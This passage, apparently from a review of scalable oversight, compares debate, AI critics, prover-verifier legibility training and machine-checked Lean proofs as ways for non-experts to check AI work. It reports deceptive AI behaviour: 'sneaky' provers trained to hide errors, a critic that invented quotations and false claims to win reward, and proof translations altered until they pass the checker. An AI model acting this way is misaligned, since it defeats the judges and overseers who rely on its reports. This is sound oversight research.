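Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage. The agreement rates with Rahman's single adviser correspond to a d′ of about 0.67, for which the formula gives 68%. The debate judges scored 70.1%. Debate therefore seems to have made people hardly any better at telling true arguments from false ones, but it took away the advantage the adviser had when nobody argued against it.

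By the same formula, debate is no better than tossing a coin if true arguments are no more convincing than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth was less of an advantage for language models than for people, and suggests that the advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. Debate also can't expose a mistake that both sides make. For example, two copies of a model that had learned an out-of-date tax rate would never argue about it. Debate may also help less when judges hold strong beliefs. It beat the single adviser by 15 points among Rahman's mainstream judges but by only 5 among the sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

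Using another AI as the judge doesn't reliably help. In Carro's tests, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the two advisers to settle their disagreement instead of trying to win. Each could adopt the other's answer, and the judge saw either the agreed answer or the point still in dispute. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges got 62.1% right, compared with 49.2% for ordinary debate. However, the judge has less to do only because the advisers do most of the judging. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and a judge who sees two AIs agree on a wrong answer will nearly always accept it.

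### A second AI that looks for faults

A critic has a simpler job than a debater, because it only has to point out what is wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize computer code that other models had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the models' criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

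The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors could read code, so they could check the line in question and reject the criticism if it was wrong.

Whether the manager could do the same depends on the criticism. The manager could easily test "Someone who starts on the 15th gets a full month's pay" by adding an invented employee and looking at the payslip. But "The rounding function fails on large inputs" is no easier to judge than the original program. The manager would have to believe or ignore it, and because serious faults are rare, most of the critic's warnings could be false.

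*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when criticism helps weaker AI judges assess answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. It helped in three of the five pairings of models, where judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer. The judges also checked the work much less when there was a critic, and treated its opinion as evidence. More rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference, so one critic and one criticism may be enough. Five pairings of AI models are weak evidence about people, but a human overseer could easily make the same mistake of trusting the critic instead of the original AI and checking neither.

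Telling people what to check has not been enough either. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of questions to research to test that answer. Specialists had confirmed that for every wrong answer, at least one item on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. People with the list got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The helpful items may have been hard to find, since they often made up less than half of a list.

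### Training a model to write work that people can check

Developers can also change the work itself so that it is easier to check. Wen's experiments rewarded a model for convincing people, whether or not it was right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tried to reward both correctness and ease of checking, using school maths problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled it. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, so the verifier gradually became harder to fool.

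Nobody trained the models on human judgements, but the effect carried over to people. As the models trained, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's.

The second result is the method's main weakness. Legible work is easier to check if the model is trying to be right, but the same training can produce a model that is better at hiding mistakes, and a reader can't tell from one solution which kind of model wrote it. The developer also needs to know the right answers during training, which is easy in school maths but much harder for the work a non-expert most needs help with.

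The human evidence for legibility training still seems to rest on this one experiment. A related method trains a model against a critic, with the aim of stopping the model from earning reward by tricking its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge is an AI that sets the reward after reading the model's answer and, in some versions, a criticism and the model's reply. When the researchers weakened the judge, training worked best with both a criticism and a reply, less well with a criticism alone, and worst with neither. Adding the reply nearly made up for the judge's weakness. But one critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that its opponent had misread the question, instead of examining the maths. Because the judge was an AI, these tests don't show whether people would find the trained model's answers easier to check.

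### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a person can sometimes rely on a proof without understanding its argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks every step. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds.

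On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the intended theorem, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step. One of those checkers took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

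None of this required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but it is an unfinished draft that still takes thirteen intermediate claims from the Lean code without proving them. Mathematicians could be sure of the result long before they had a usable explanation of it.

People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what they thought it meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a simple example of a mismatch. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone wrote this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers, the statement would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

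Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A statement that is true for the wrong reason is more dangerous. Suppose the agent proved that its program pays every employee on a list correctly, but had defined the list so that it was always empty. The proof would pass every check, but the manager would learn nothing about whether the program pays people correctly.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Other theorems depend on much longer definitions. A recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He also looked at 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code did not state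 the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

A machine check also doesn't show that a written argument accompanying the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it passes. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, did not correspond to its written proof. A written explanation can therefore be wrong even when the formal theorem is correct, and could mislead readers who rely on it to understand the result.

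The checker can have faults too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture, produced with AI assistance in July 2026. It exploited one bug to get past Lean's kernel and another to get past an out-of-date version of an independent checker. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within hours of the report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has since gained a checker that is formally proved unable to accept a contradiction. The Riemann proof also passed this new checker.

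### Why medicine and teaching rarely allow a proof

A formal proof needs a precisely stated claim. "This mole is a melanoma" is a claim about a patient's cells, and logic alone cannot establish a fact about those cells from the pixels of a photograph. A computer could prove that an AI had applied the ABCDE rules correctly to a set of measurements, but not that the measurements were right or that the rules fit this patient. An essay mark is even harder to prove correct, because markers often disagree about it.

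Proofs can check some parts of such work. A hospital could ask for a proof that a prescribing program never exceeds the maximum dose for a patient's weight, and a school could ask for a proof that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. These proofs rule out some errors, but most of the decisions that doctors and teachers find hard can't be checked this way.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person question a single AI and accept its claim only if the claim passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. If a false claim had at most a one in four chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would pass all five checks in a series at most once in 1,024 times, however eloquent the AI was. Checks with a known error rate are hard to find, though, and in a clinic they are unlikely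 to be independent, since one misleading scan could let a false claim pass several of them.

### What each method requires of the person

| Method | What the person does | What the person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Compares two arguments | Some ability to recognise the better argument, ideally from evidence they can check | Both AIs make the same mistake, or the false argument is just as convincing |
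| Critique | Tests each reported fault | A way to test it without redoing the work | The critic invents faults or misses real ones |
| Legibility training | Follows the solution step by step | Enough knowledge to check each step | A model that means to mislead becomes harder to catch |
| Computer-checked proof | Confirms that the formal statement says what they meant | The ability to read that statement, or an expert who can | The proof is valid but proves the wrong thing |

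Making the manager commit to an answer first, as in the experiments on meals, would help little, because the manager has no answer to give. A critic would be the most practical help, provided that someone asked it for faults that show up on a payslip. A proof that the program follows the tax rules would be far stronger, but someone who understands both tax law and Lean would first have to write those rules as a formal statement. They would only have to do this once for each set of rules, and every charity in the country could then use that statement to check its own program.
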